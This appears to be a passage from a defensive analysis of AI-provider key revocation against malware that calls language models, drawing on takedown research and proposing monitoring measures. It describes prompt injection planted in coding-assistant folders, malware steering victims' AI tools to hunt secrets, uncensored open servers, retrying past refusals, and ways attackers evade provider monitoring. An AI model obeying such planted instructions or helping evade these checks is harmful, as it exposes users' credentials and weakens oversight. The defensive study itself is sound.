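The gap may also have widened for the hardest work. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability ever in two closed models from April 2026, and warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

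Known malware doesn't need the most capable models. PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. That model and the one PROMPTSPY uses both come from Google's range of smaller, cheaper models. LAMEHUG gets its one-line commands from an open-weight model, and the "AI theater" stealer uses GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the NYU experiments, even the 20-billion-parameter model wrote working code to list a machine's files in every run.

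The quality gap therefore does little to keep today's malware dependent on providers. Attackers probably use hosted models because somebody else supplies the hardware. The strongest open-weight models that AISI evaluated are far too large to run on an ordinary victim's computer, so an attacker would have to run them on a server or pay someone else to. If he pays a commercial host, he again has a key that can be revoked.

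Attackers have little financial reason to avoid those hosts. At advertised prices, a long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For an attacker, the main benefit of running his own copy is escaping monitoring and revocation. He may not avoid many refusals by doing so, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused AISI's tasks only occasionally, and repeating the request a few times got an answer.

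Malware that had to find its own way through a well-defended network would probably benefit from a better model. Attackers already combine different kinds of model in tools run on their own servers. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* ("Google issues a worrying warning about AI in the hands of cybercriminals") describes one such tool, exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed test server. The tool compares the code of popular web applications before and after each security fix, identifies the flaw, and attacks sites automatically.

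The tool connects to both leading models and local ones, and a Russian comment in its configuration file marks where to put the model keys. If a provider revoked those keys, the tool could presumably continue with its local models, though it might find fewer flaws. Malware built the same way would keep working after a revocation, but less well.

### Model servers that anyone can use

Many people and companies run open-weight models on their own computers with a program called Ollama. Some of these computers accept requests from anyone on the internet. An attacker who finds one can use its model without buying hardware, breaking into anything or needing an API key.

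The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied such servers for 293 days and found thousands, according to *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States. Many ran versions of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and in hundreds of cases somebody had deliberately removed the model's safeguards.

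A total collected over nearly ten months doesn't show how many servers an attacker could use on a particular day, because some may have been open only briefly. The study also leaves the amount of misuse unclear. The researchers could read the owners' standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those, or about 2% of all the models observed, could enable harmful activity. But these instructions reflect what the owner wanted, and an outsider who sends requests to a harmless server doesn't change them, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how often servers are hijacked.

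Outsiders clearly look for open servers, since silver.inc resold access to them. The malware families described so far don't rely on open servers, though adapting a family to use them would take little work. PromptLock, for example, uses the request format that Ollama and most commercial services share.

Malware that used one open server would stop getting answers if the owner added a password, switched the machine off or replaced the model. But an attacker could include a list of servers, which would be harder to shut down than a list of keys. LAMEHUG's keys all came from one company, whereas open servers have unconnected owners in many countries, so nobody can shut them all down at once.

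The formula for independent failures, 1 − q^N, therefore fits open servers much better than it fits keys. Suppose, for illustration, that each server has a 90% chance of having closed by a given date. If malware has 10 addresses, the chance that at least one still works is 65%. With 50 addresses, it is over 99%.

Defenders who have the malware file can read the server addresses in it and block them on their own networks, but this protects only the companies that do it. They can also contact the servers' owners one at a time. A hosting company could disconnect its customers' open servers, but that would punish the customers for carelessness. The models' developers can do nothing, because they gave up control of the models by releasing them.

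Relying on a stranger's server makes the malware less reliable. The attacker can't choose which model the server runs, and the machine may be slow or busy. He also can't trust its answers, just as he couldn't trust a gateway's. For example, a researcher who runs an open server as bait could send PromptLock harmless code.

### The victim's own AI tools

QUIETVAULT needs no server or key from its operator. It is written in JavaScript and mainly steals tokens for GitHub and for NPM, the largest public collection of JavaScript packages. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it also looks for AI command-line tools on the infected machine and prompts them to search for other secrets. Programmers use these tools to read and edit files, so searching folders is normal for the tools. The malware then posts what it finds to a public GitHub repository.

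Of the programs in Google's November 2025 list that use a language model, only QUIETVAULT and LAMEHUG had been seen in real operations. Neither seems to have depended on an account that the attacker opened and paid for.

In the best-known attack of this kind, in August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software. Installing them also ran a program that stole credentials and matches Google's description of QUIETVAULT. The program looked for AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, so no single provider could have stopped it.

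Developers were ideal victims because they are more likely than most people to have an AI coding tool installed and signed in, and their machines tend to hold credentials for other systems. The same malware might find no AI tool to use on an ordinary office computer.

The safeguards in the victim's AI tool also limit the attacker. In the NYU experiments, the share of runs in which the two models extracted sensitive files ranged from 10% to 100%, mostly because one model kept refusing. A tool that refuses to search for passwords would block that part of the attack, but QUIETVAULT would still have the GitHub and NPM tokens because it doesn't need AI to steal those.

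The criminal group UNC6780 has tried a related method with its credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, which hides files in the folders where AI coding assistants keep their settings. IT-Administrator reports that these files use prompt injection, which is text planted so that a model treats it as instructions from its user. The assistant then runs commands in the background. As with QUIETVAULT, the requests to the model come from the victim's own account.

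A provider can still act against this kind of malware, because every request reaches its servers. But after a revocation the victim will probably sign in again, and any malware still on the machine can use the new session. Revocation also tends to come too late, since the malware needs only one successful search. Refusing the malware's prompt would be more useful, because the provider could do that for every customer at once and before the search finished.

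The credentials that QUIETVAULT steals are a better target for revocation than the one it borrows. It posts the stolen credentials in public repositories, where both GitHub's scanning and other thieves can find them. GitHub and NPM can then revoke the tokens, ideally before anyone uses them to tamper with more software.

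## How good is the evidence that revocation reduces harm?

Published reports are good evidence that providers cut some attackers off, but weak evidence that this protected anyone. In its November 2025 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group repeatedly states that Google disabled the attacker's assets and used what it had learned to strengthen Gemini. The accounts of PROMPTFLUX, PROMPTSPY and SesameOp omit the facts needed to judge the effect: how many infected machines had been using the service, how many of them lost something the attacker needed, and whether the same malware came back with a new key.

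Even if an attacker disappeared after a revocation, it would be hard to credit the revocation. Iranian state hackers, whom Google calls TEMP.Zagros, revealed the address of their command-and-control server and an encryption key in a script they asked Gemini to help with. Google used this information to disrupt their campaign more widely, disabled their assets and changed the model. If the hackers had then disappeared, any of these measures could have been the main reason.

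### Which cases get published

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers only operations that Anthropic found and disrupted, so its success rate is necessarily 100%. If 100 attackers misused a model and the provider noticed 20, it could truthfully report that it stopped all 20, and readers wouldn't learn about the other 80.

It isn't clear whether the published cases overstate or understate how long misuse usually lasts. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". An attacker whose key works for three weeks has time to do notable things, so the three weeks in the ShinyHunters case may be longer than usual for misuse that a provider detects. But misuse that nobody detects probably lasts longer still.

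Many of the samples were also only experiments, and revoking an experiment's key can at most prevent future harm. SesameOp is the only named program that was used in a real break-in and had its key revoked in a reported action by a provider, but it didn't use a model. So there is almost no evidence that revocation has stopped a program that calls a model from harming real victims.

Google and Anthropic are also reporting on their own performance. Their accounts may be accurate, and they have records that nobody else has, but outsiders can't check how many cases they missed.

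Researchers have measured other takedowns much better, and their results suggest what to expect from revocation.

### Phishing sites

A phishing site imitates a bank or another company to collect visitors' passwords. Banks ask hosting companies to remove these sites, and *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) measured how long this takes. For eight weeks, Moore and Clayton collected reports from PhishTank, a public list of suspected phishing sites that volunteers check, and tested each site twice an hour until it vanished or changed. The 1,695 ordinary sites lasted an average of 62 hours after being reported, but the median was 20 hours, and one site survived for more than 17 weeks. These figures somewhat overstate how long sites lasted, because Moore and Clayton had to leave out those that had already disappeared when they first looked.

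The lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median lifetime is e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). The fitted values of 3.01 and 1.47 give a median of 20 hours and a mean of 60 hours. Moore and Clayton attribute the long tail to the number of conditions that removal depends on, such as whether anyone detects the site and whether the hosting company is used to such requests. Revoking a key depends on a similar series of conditions, so key lifetimes may be skewed in the same way.

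If key lifetimes are similarly skewed, a provider that published only its median would look better than it should, because the share of time that malware has a working key, L / (L + R), depends on the mean. If keys lasted as long as these phishing sites and an operator took a day to replace one, his malware would have a working key 72% of the time. Using the median instead would give 45%.

Moore and Clayton also estimated the harm, using daily visitor statistics from 20 sites and 414 responses that phishers had left exposed, about half of which looked genuine. They concluded that a site catches about 18 victims if it disappears within a day of the report, and 8 more for each further day. Removing it after one day instead of five therefore saves about 32 people, but not the first 18. Judging revocation in the same way would require knowing how many more victims each extra day of a working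 key adds.

How long a key stayed active isn't enough to show whether revoking it reduced harm. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper (2009) describes a study that compared the lifetimes of phishing sites with the times when criminals sent the emails advertising them, to find out whether long-lived sites did any harm. Similarly, a key can keep working long after the last infected machine has stopped using it.

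The rock-phish gang pooled its domains (web addresses) and hacked machines. When a hosting company removed a machine, the gang's sites switched to another, and the gang quickly added replacements. Hosting companies and domain sellers constantly removed parts of the pool, but the sites failed completely only once, when all the servers that translated the gang's domains into machine addresses went down together. A gateway with a pool of stolen keys should be similarly hard to stop by revoking one key at a time.

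Revoking a key is in one respect easier than taking down a phishing site, because a model provider can do it itself, whereas a bank has to persuade a hosting company to act. But the provider has to know about the key first. According to CircleID (2008), phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them didn't know about them, often because competitors hadn't shared their lists. The provider may also have less reason to hurry. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found that the incentives of whoever requests a removal affect its speed more than anything else. A bank loses money while a phishing site is up, but a model provider bears little of the harm that malware does to its victims.

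### DDoS-for-hire services

A DDoS attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks to people with no technical skill for as little as a few dollars a month. In December 2018 the FBI took action against 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks.

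Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a much larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, typically within a day, and 23 never did. In May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours.

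The returning booters had about 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. But the seizures were meant to reduce attacks, so Vu and colleagues also used interrupted time-series analysis. This method estimates the trend and seasonal pattern in the data and tests whether the counts after an intervention differ from the counts expected. The table shows their results for the December 2022 seizures, with the modelled fall calculated from their regression coefficients.

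| Source of attack counts | Weekly attacks before and after | Modelled fall | Significant fall at Christmas 2021 too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% | Yes |
| AmpPot, another decoy network | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% | No |
| Customers of the security company Netscout (only the type of attack most associated with booters) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% | Yes |
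| The booters' own published statistics | 55 million to 45 million | 13% | No |

All four falls were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 62%. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, and the last column shows that two of the four sources recorded a significant fall a year earlier, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the seizures' effect. The effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the May 2023 seizures had no significant effect in any of the four sources. The two largest booters survived both operations, and new small ones appeared.

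The operation would have looked like a lasting success if judged by the number of seized domains or by visits to the returning sites. A count of revoked keys could likewise make revocation look more effective than it is.

The comparison with booters works best for resellers of stolen model access, who also have customers to lose. Booters suffered partly because their customers had to find a new address. PROMPTSPY's installed copies can receive a new key automatically, so its operator should recover more fully than a booter does. Malware with a hardcoded key and no way to receive updates should do worse than a booter, because it can't switch to a new supplier. Booter attacks are also frequent enough to count every week, while malware that calls models has few known victims.

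### TrickBot

TrickBot was a large network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, among other things. In September 2020, somebody sent the infected machines a faulty configuration to cut them off from their control servers. Intel 471's *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020) attributes this to US Cyber Command and says the operators recovered within 24 hours. When it happened again, they took longer to recover and lost an unknown number of machines. TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted almost 10,000 downloads of the faulty configuration but called the result a short-term setback.

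Microsoft then obtained a court order against the control servers. It claimed in its first announcement, quoted by Sophos, that the operators could no longer start new infections. Within days, Intel 471's *That was quick* reported that TrickBot was back. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers they first identified and 58 of the 59 the operators added later, or 94% of the total. By 6 November Intel 471 could find no working control server. Three days later it saw a new version of TrickBot in a spam campaign.

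By March 2021, *TrickBot Malware* (2021), a warning by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, was reporting a significant increase in emails that tried to install TrickBot. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown. How successful the takedown looked depended heavily on the date, and Microsoft itself warned against relying on a single snapshot.

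Whether the disruption of TrickBot looked successful also depended on what people counted. While TrickBot's servers were failing, the criminals behind it continued their ransomware attacks with another program, BazarLoader. Someone who tracked only TrickBot would have recorded the disruption as a success.

Revoking a key resembles the TrickBot takedown attempt because the defender removes something the malware needs while the machines stay infected. The Record's *TrickBot Operators Show Signs of Pivoting After Takedown Attempt* cites an analyst who thought the operators had lost access to existing infections, even though they were already sending new spam. Revoking a hardcoded key would probably have a similar result, with old copies losing the model and new copies arriving with a new key. The damage to the attacker should usually be smaller, though, because TrickBot's operators lost the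 servers they used to control infected machines, while malware that loses only its model may keep its command-and-control channel. Revocation also takes the defender less effort than the takedown attempt, which required Microsoft to return to court repeatedly and work with hosting companies around the world.

### What to measure

Five measures would show whether revocation works, though each can mislead.

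| Measure | Definition | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Median key lifetime | The key lifetime that half of the keys exceed | A few very long-lived keys hardly affect the median, so the mean is needed too |
| Working keys at capture | Share of samples whose key still worked when a researcher first obtained the file | Authors who upload their own unfinished malware to test it |
| Time until return | Time from revocation until the same malware family gets an answer from any model again | Researchers may not recognize a rewritten version |
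| Loss of function | Share of active infections that can no longer do the malware's main job | A refused request doesn't show what the program does next |
| Displacement | Share of the lost activity that reappears with another provider or a local model | No single provider can see it |

Some keys will still be working when a study ends. A provider that calculates the average key lifetime only from revoked keys will underestimate it, because it leaves out the keys it has been slowest to revoke. Suppose six of ten keys last 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 days, and the other four still work after 30 days. The six revoked keys lasted two days on average, but the average for all ten is at least 13 days.

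### A feasible study

An independent research group and one or more providers could do such a study without leaving any malware running for the experiment.

1. The researchers collect samples that call a hosted model, record when each first appeared, and give the provider the keys. They don't try the keys themselves, since many belong to innocent customers.
2. The provider looks up when the misuse of each key began, whether the key still worked on the day the sample appeared, when the provider revoked it, and when it last accepted a request.
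3. The researchers run each sample in an isolated laboratory where every model request fails, and record whether the malware can still do its main job.
4. For a year, the provider looks for the same prompts under other keys, while the researchers look for new versions of the malware.
5. They publish results after 30, 90 and 365 days, having fixed those dates in advance so that nobody can choose the most flattering one.

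Requests refused after revocation would be especially useful, because the provider could use them to estimate how many infected machines had lost access. Malware may keep sending requests with a revoked key. Vu and colleagues redirected the seized booter domains to their own page and found that one customer's software was still ordering attacks there months later, always with the same API key. Combined with the laboratory tests, the provider's estimate would give the share of infections that lose function.

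Finding out what would have happened without the revocation is harder. A provider can't ethically leave half of the keys working for comparison. It could compare keys it revoked quickly with keys that stayed active longer for an unrelated reason, such as a report sent to the wrong address. It could also compare types of malware. If revocation itself causes the drop in activity, malware like HONESTCUE, which can't attack a new machine without the model, should decline much more than malware like PROMPTFLUX, which uses the model only for disguise.

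A British campaign shows how useful a comparison group can be. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people in Britain that DDoS attacks are illegal. *Booting the booters* evaluated several such police measures. According to Vu and colleagues' summary of its findings, attacks on British targets stayed flat during the adverts while attacks on other countries kept rising. This is much better evidence of an effect than a flat trend in Britain alone would have been.

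Researchers could run a true experiment on the resale market with volunteers. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) did this for illicit markets in general and found that partly disrupting deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. Unreliable keys might have the same effects on the resale market, although volunteers may not behave like criminals.

### What could spoil the results

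The small number of known malware families is the most serious limit. If five of ten families returned within a year, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 19% to 81%. Vu and colleagues had 48 booters in one operation and 11 in the other, and still thought these were too few to test reliably whether return times had changed. Stolen keys in general are far more common, so the study could measure key lifetime well even if it showed little about how often malware returns.

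Security researchers also run captured malware, and each run can look like a new infection. Automated visitors made up about 15% of the traffic to the seized booter sites at first and 40% to 50% by the end, as real customers gave up. A growing share of the refused requests from old malware may likewise come from analysts. Counting internet addresses doesn't reliably show how many machines are infected, because one machine can use several addresses, many machines can share an address, and a gateway hides the machines behind it completely.

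Attackers may also stop for reasons other than revocation. LAMEHUG's requests, for example, would have mostly stopped soon after the emails went out, whether or not anyone revoked its keys. An attacker may also abandon a program because a security company has just described it publicly.

A malware family that seems to have disappeared may still be in use with different code. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt any program that was detected. Researchers could easily mistake a rebuilt program for a new family or miss it. Its prompts might identify it more reliably than its code, unless the attacker has the prompts rewritten too.

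Displacement requires data from several providers. If activity at the provider that revokes the keys falls from P₀ to P₁, while activity by the same attackers elsewhere rises from E₀ to E₁, the displaced share is

D = (E₁ − E₀) / (P₀ − P₁).

Suppose the number of infected machines using the provider's models falls from 1,000 to 100, while the number using other models rises from 200 to 650. Then D is 50%. The provider would report a fall of 90%, but the total has fallen by 38%, from 1,200 to 750. Providers could measure part of this shift by comparing fingerprints of known malicious prompts, without sharing customers' conversations. They would still miss an attacker who had moved to a model on his own server. Researchers could discover that move only from new malware samples or infected machines.

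## What should providers monitor and do besides revoking keys?

In 2026 Anthropic suspended a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that were collecting its models' answers, and the operator quickly moved the traffic to a second pool. Anthropic attributes both pools to the Chinese company Alibaba and says Alibaba used the answers to train its own models. AI News reports that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A provider can't keep up with such operators by removing one key or account at a time. Malware that can receive new keys poses the same problem on a smaller scale, so the provider has to recognize the attacker by something other than the key.

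### What stays the same when the key changes

| Feature | Why it may survive a change of key | What makes it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording in the prompt | The author wrote it into the malware | The operator can send new wording to some malware |
| Timing of requests | The program follows a schedule or a set order | Ordinary software does too |
| Registration and payment details | The same person tends to open accounts in the same way | With a stolen key, these details are the victim's |
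| Network address | Requests keep passing through the same server | Many unrelated users can share an address |

For known malware, the prompt is probably the best signal to monitor. SentinelLABS found malware by searching files for prompts, and a provider can search its traffic for the same wording. It should match only the fixed part of the prompt, since a program like the Sliver dropper adds details that differ between machines.

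Looking for identical prompts from different customers can work even when the prompts look harmless, as HONESTCUE's do. If dozens of unrelated customers send the same unusual paragraph word for word, they are probably all running the same program. An analyst can then find out whether that program is malware or something harmless, such as a popular app or an exercise from a programming course.

Looking across many requests can also reveal abuse that a provider can't see in a single one. Anthropic describes a group of dating apps whose users paid to exchange messages with invented people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that the users were being deceived for money.

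Volume and repetition are stronger evidence of misuse than timing. PROMPTFLUX sends requests every hour, but so does a program that summarizes the news hourly. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test attacks on them. Malware that needs only two answers per machine won't stand out by volume or repetition in the same way.

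Registration details help providers spot attackers who open their own accounts. The accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from a home. Many honest customers use one of these, but thousands of new accounts that use all three are much more suspicious. To avoid detection, some attackers use special browsers that make each registration seem to come from a different computer.

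Network addresses can connect keys that have nothing else in common. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises providers to build detection signals from network data about gateways. It says such data helps with its own disruptions but doesn't explain which signals it uses. One plausible signal is a single server using keys that belong to a dozen unrelated companies. Another is a key that has been used from the same office for a year and is suddenly used from a known gateway.

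Signals like these might have helped against a French-speaking hacker who attacked political parties and media organizations in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic, he ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated them so that his requests blended in with those of each key's owner. Each owner would have seen only a little extra traffic. The provider could have looked at all the keys together, but it would still have needed some feature that linked them.

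### Grouping requests across keys

An investigation might go like this:

1. Analysts start with something they know is bad, such as the prompt in a captured malware sample.
2. They look for its fixed wording in requests that use other keys.
3. They compare the matching accounts and look for features that these accounts share and most customers don't.
4. They use those features to find related accounts that haven't sent the prompt yet, which may be the attacker's spares.
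5. They separate stolen keys from accounts that the attacker opened, because the owners of stolen keys need help.
6. They act on the whole group at once, so that the attacker can't move to a spare account after the first one fails.

Step 3 matters because malware is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider has 10 million active keys and that malware uses 50 of them. A feature that appears in 90% of the malware's keys and only 0.1% of the others would flag 45 malicious keys and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the provider also requires a second feature that is equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag about 40 malicious keys and 10 innocent ones.

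The features often won't be independent. Customers of a legitimate gateway share its network address and may also share its software and request format, so a second match adds little evidence. A fixed prompt and an unusual payment pattern are a better pair because they are less likely to occur together by chance.

Grouping accounts can also reveal activity that looks modest in each one. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days to copy the reasoning of Anthropic's models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of the operation. If Zhipu spread them evenly across the accounts and days, each account made about 280 a day, which is unremarkable for a business.

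Gateways that pool customers' traffic are the main difficulty. Some of the accounts that Anthropic connected to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three companies used the same resellers. Grouping accounts by network address may therefore identify a reseller instead of one of its customers. Identifying the reseller is enough to close a criminal reseller's accounts, but the provider has to examine the prompts to find one customer's malware in the pooled traffic.

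Malware operators could weaken prompt matching by updating prompts remotely. If a future version of PROMPTSPY received its entire prompt this way, its operator could change the wording whenever they changed the key. The provider would then have to compare the meaning of requests instead of their exact words, which would produce more false matches.

Sometimes the provider doesn't have the data it needs to find malware. Anthropic found that account networks spread their traffic over its own service and other companies' clouds, so possibly no single company sees all of it. Some business customers also arrange for a provider not to keep their prompts, which means it can't search them later for newly discovered malware. If its contract allows, the provider could check new requests as they arrive and keep only a note of any match. It still needs some billing records, which can show an unusual rise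 in use but not the cause.

### Revoke, restrict or watch?

Once a provider suspects that malware is using a key, it can revoke the key, limit what the key can do, or leave it working for a while to learn more about the attacker.

The main argument for revoking a key at once is how quickly attackers can use it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours, or at least 23 a second, before anyone revoked the credentials. In the Jet Night case, the victim's bill grew by roughly $2,000 a minute, so an hour of watching would have added about $125,000. Delay may also harm people the provider can't see, because every answer the model gives HONESTCUE could mean another infected machine.

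Restricting a key makes more sense than revoking it when the owner's product depends on it. The provider can lower the key's rate limit, cap its spending or refuse only the requests that contain the malware's prompt. The owner's customers then notice little or nothing. But the attacker still has the key and can reword the prompt or use the key for something else, so the restriction should last only the few hours the owner needs to install a new key.

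Google Threat Intelligence Group says it has another kind of restriction for companies that copy its models: real-time defenses that can make Gemini's answers less useful for training a competing model. For malware, a plain refusal is safer than a similar defense that sends back harmless code. The malware would run that code on a stranger's computer without permission, and a mistake could damage the computer.

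The best reason to watch an attacker is that he reveals more as he works. Anthropic discovered a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax to copy its models while the campaign was still running, and followed it from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's own model. When Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

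Monitoring can also identify the people attackers plan to target. A hacking group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC6418 target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. A provider that noticed such requests in time could warn the intended victims.

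A simple calculation seems to favor watching a known key before revoking it. Suppose an attacker has four keys that each allow the same amount of harm per hour, and the provider knows about one. Leaving that key active for two hours allows two more hours of harm. If watching it reveals the other three, and each would otherwise have worked for three more weeks, revoking them prevents about 1,500 hours of harm.

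But the provider could probably have found the other three without leaving the first one active. Revoking a key doesn't erase the records of how the attacker used it. Installed copies of the malware may also keep sending requests, and the provider can see where each refused request came from. If PROMPTSPY's operator responds by sending out a new key, the same fixed prompt will appear under that key. Revocation can expose an attacker's spare keys, as long as the provider can reliably recognize the attacker.

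Watching is most useful when the provider has no such way, or when it hasn't kept the records. Who is harmed in the meantime also matters. MiniMax's campaign mainly harmed Anthropic, which could decide for itself how much more harm to accept. Malware harms infected people and the owner of a stolen key, who haven't agreed to it.

| Situation | A reasonable first step |
|---|---|
| A stolen key with fast-rising charges | Revoke it and contact the owner by a second route as well as email |
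| A stolen key that a live product needs, with little misuse and a recognizable malicious prompt | Refuse the matching requests, cap spending and give the owner a short deadline to replace the key |
| Accounts the attacker opened, with malware already on victims' machines | Search existing records for related accounts, then suspend them all the same day |
| An account the attacker opened, with no known victims and no reliable way to recognize him again | Watch for a short period fixed in advance |

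If the provider leaves a stolen key active to monitor it, the provider should pay for the attacker's use during that time. Otherwise, the key's owner is paying for an investigation they haven't been told about.

### What the owner loses and needs to know

The owner of a stolen key faces other problems besides the bill. Revocation can interrupt his product, his staff have to find out how the thief got in, and he may come under suspicion himself. Anthropic points out that a stolen key helps an attacker hide, because the activity appears to be the owner's. A provider that doesn't check whether a key was stolen might mistake the victim for the attacker and suspend his whole account.

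If a provider only tells the owner that a key has leaked and asks them to create a new one, the owner may be no better off. Anthropic found criminals who set up websites offering cheap access to AI models and got visitors to install a program that stole their credentials. If a victim or provider noticed the theft and reset the account, the program stole the new session from the same computer. In such cases, the owner has to clean the computer before signing in again.

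Company owners need to look for other changes. In one of Mandiant's cases, intruders had disguised a backdoor account as an internal tool for reducing bills, according to Help Net Security. Mandiant's first piece of advice is to watch for changes to AI accounts and services. A useful notice would therefore tell the owner:

- which key the attacker used, and when the misuse seems to have begun;
- which models and network addresses were involved;
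- whether anyone recently created other keys or switched on new services;
- when the key will stop working, or that it already has.

The provider should send this warning to more than one person. xAI's leaked key kept working for two months after GitGuardian warned the developer who had published it. An intruder who controls an account may also be able to read or delete messages sent to it.

Providers will sometimes revoke the wrong key. If the account still works, the owner can usually create a new key in minutes, though a small company whose product fails at night may lose hours. Wrongly suspending an account is worse because the owner can't undo it.

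Suspending accounts as a group can cut off many ordinary customers at once. If 1% of the accounts in a group of 20,000 belonged to ordinary customers, 200 people would lose access. AI News reports that reseller networks deliberately mix ordinary requests with the traffic of companies copying a model, which makes some mistakes likely. The provider should have a person review borderline accounts and offer a quick appeal.

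An identity check is a milder step than immediate suspension. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. This raises the cost of running thousands of fake accounts. It won't stop everyone, since the same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated identity checks on trading and shopping sites. He also built fake verification pages that captured real people's verified sessions after they completed the check. Some honest customers also won't want to send identity documents to an AI company.

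### Limits that make a stolen key less useful

The owner and the provider can reduce the damage before anyone steals a key.

**Narrow permissions** restrict a key to certain services or actions. They stopped attackers from running models with the Amazon keys that Entro leaked, and they would have blocked access to Gemini with the map keys that Truffle Security found. They don't help if the owner's application and the malware need the same model.

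With **address restrictions**, the provider accepts a key only when the request comes from an approved network address. This is probably the most effective limit against malware that carries a stolen key, because the infected machines are scattered over many networks and their addresses are unlikely to be on the owner's list. An attacker can get around it by sending requests through a machine inside the owner's network. It also doesn't suit apps that call the model directly from customers' phones, because the phones' addresses keep changing.

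**Spending caps** stop a key or account once it has used a set amount. A firm cap of $500 would have prevented over 99% of the $82,314.44 bill that one user reported on Reddit. The cap has to take effect quickly, because if charges build up at $2,000 a minute, a provider that updates its totals every ten minutes could overshoot by $20,000. A cap also won't stop a dropper that spends only a few cents. Once a thief reaches the limit, the owner's application stops too.

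**Short-lived credentials** expire automatically, for instance after an hour. A one-hour credential stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, so writing it into a malware file would be almost pointless. However, the owner's software needs a way to obtain new credentials, and a thief who gets hold of it can obtain them too.

An intruder who controls the whole account can undo most of these limits. TechRadar reports that one attacker signed his victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose the most expensive models. The provider could make this harder by requiring a second person's approval or a one-day delay before anyone raises a cap or removes a restriction.

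By 2025 the large providers offered some of these controls. Google Cloud let customers tie a key to particular addresses, and OpenAI let them restrict what a key could do. Anthropic let them set spending limits for a workspace, which is a group of keys and users. Amazon had introduced keys for its model service that expire within 12 hours. Customers generally had to choose these limits themselves, and people who publish keys by accident may be the least likely to do so. Google's decision to reject unrestricted standard keys for Gemini from June 2026 therefore matters more than another optional setting would.

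Usage limits set by the account holder don't protect against an attacker who opens his own account, since he chooses the limits. A provider can give every new account a low cap until it has a history of normal payment. That would hurt resellers, but malware that sends one short request per machine could stay below almost any cap a real customer would accept.

### After a ban, and at the next provider

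Anthropic, like Google after PROMPTFLUX, uses what it learns from the accounts it closes to improve its safeguards. After a Russian media operation misused Claude, Anthropic built automated detection based on the operation's behavior.

Attackers can return after a disruption. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one case, an influence operation that was probably from Russia. After it returned, it used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models.

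Banning an attacker at one company leaves their accounts at others untouched. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Gateways make this easy. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a hacking group linked to China used one that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own AI model, ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google disabled every account and project it had connected to Xanthorox, but Google could not disable accounts at other companies.

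Better safeguards at one provider can also send attackers to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards were spoiling the results. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Anthropic model and to another American company's best model, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

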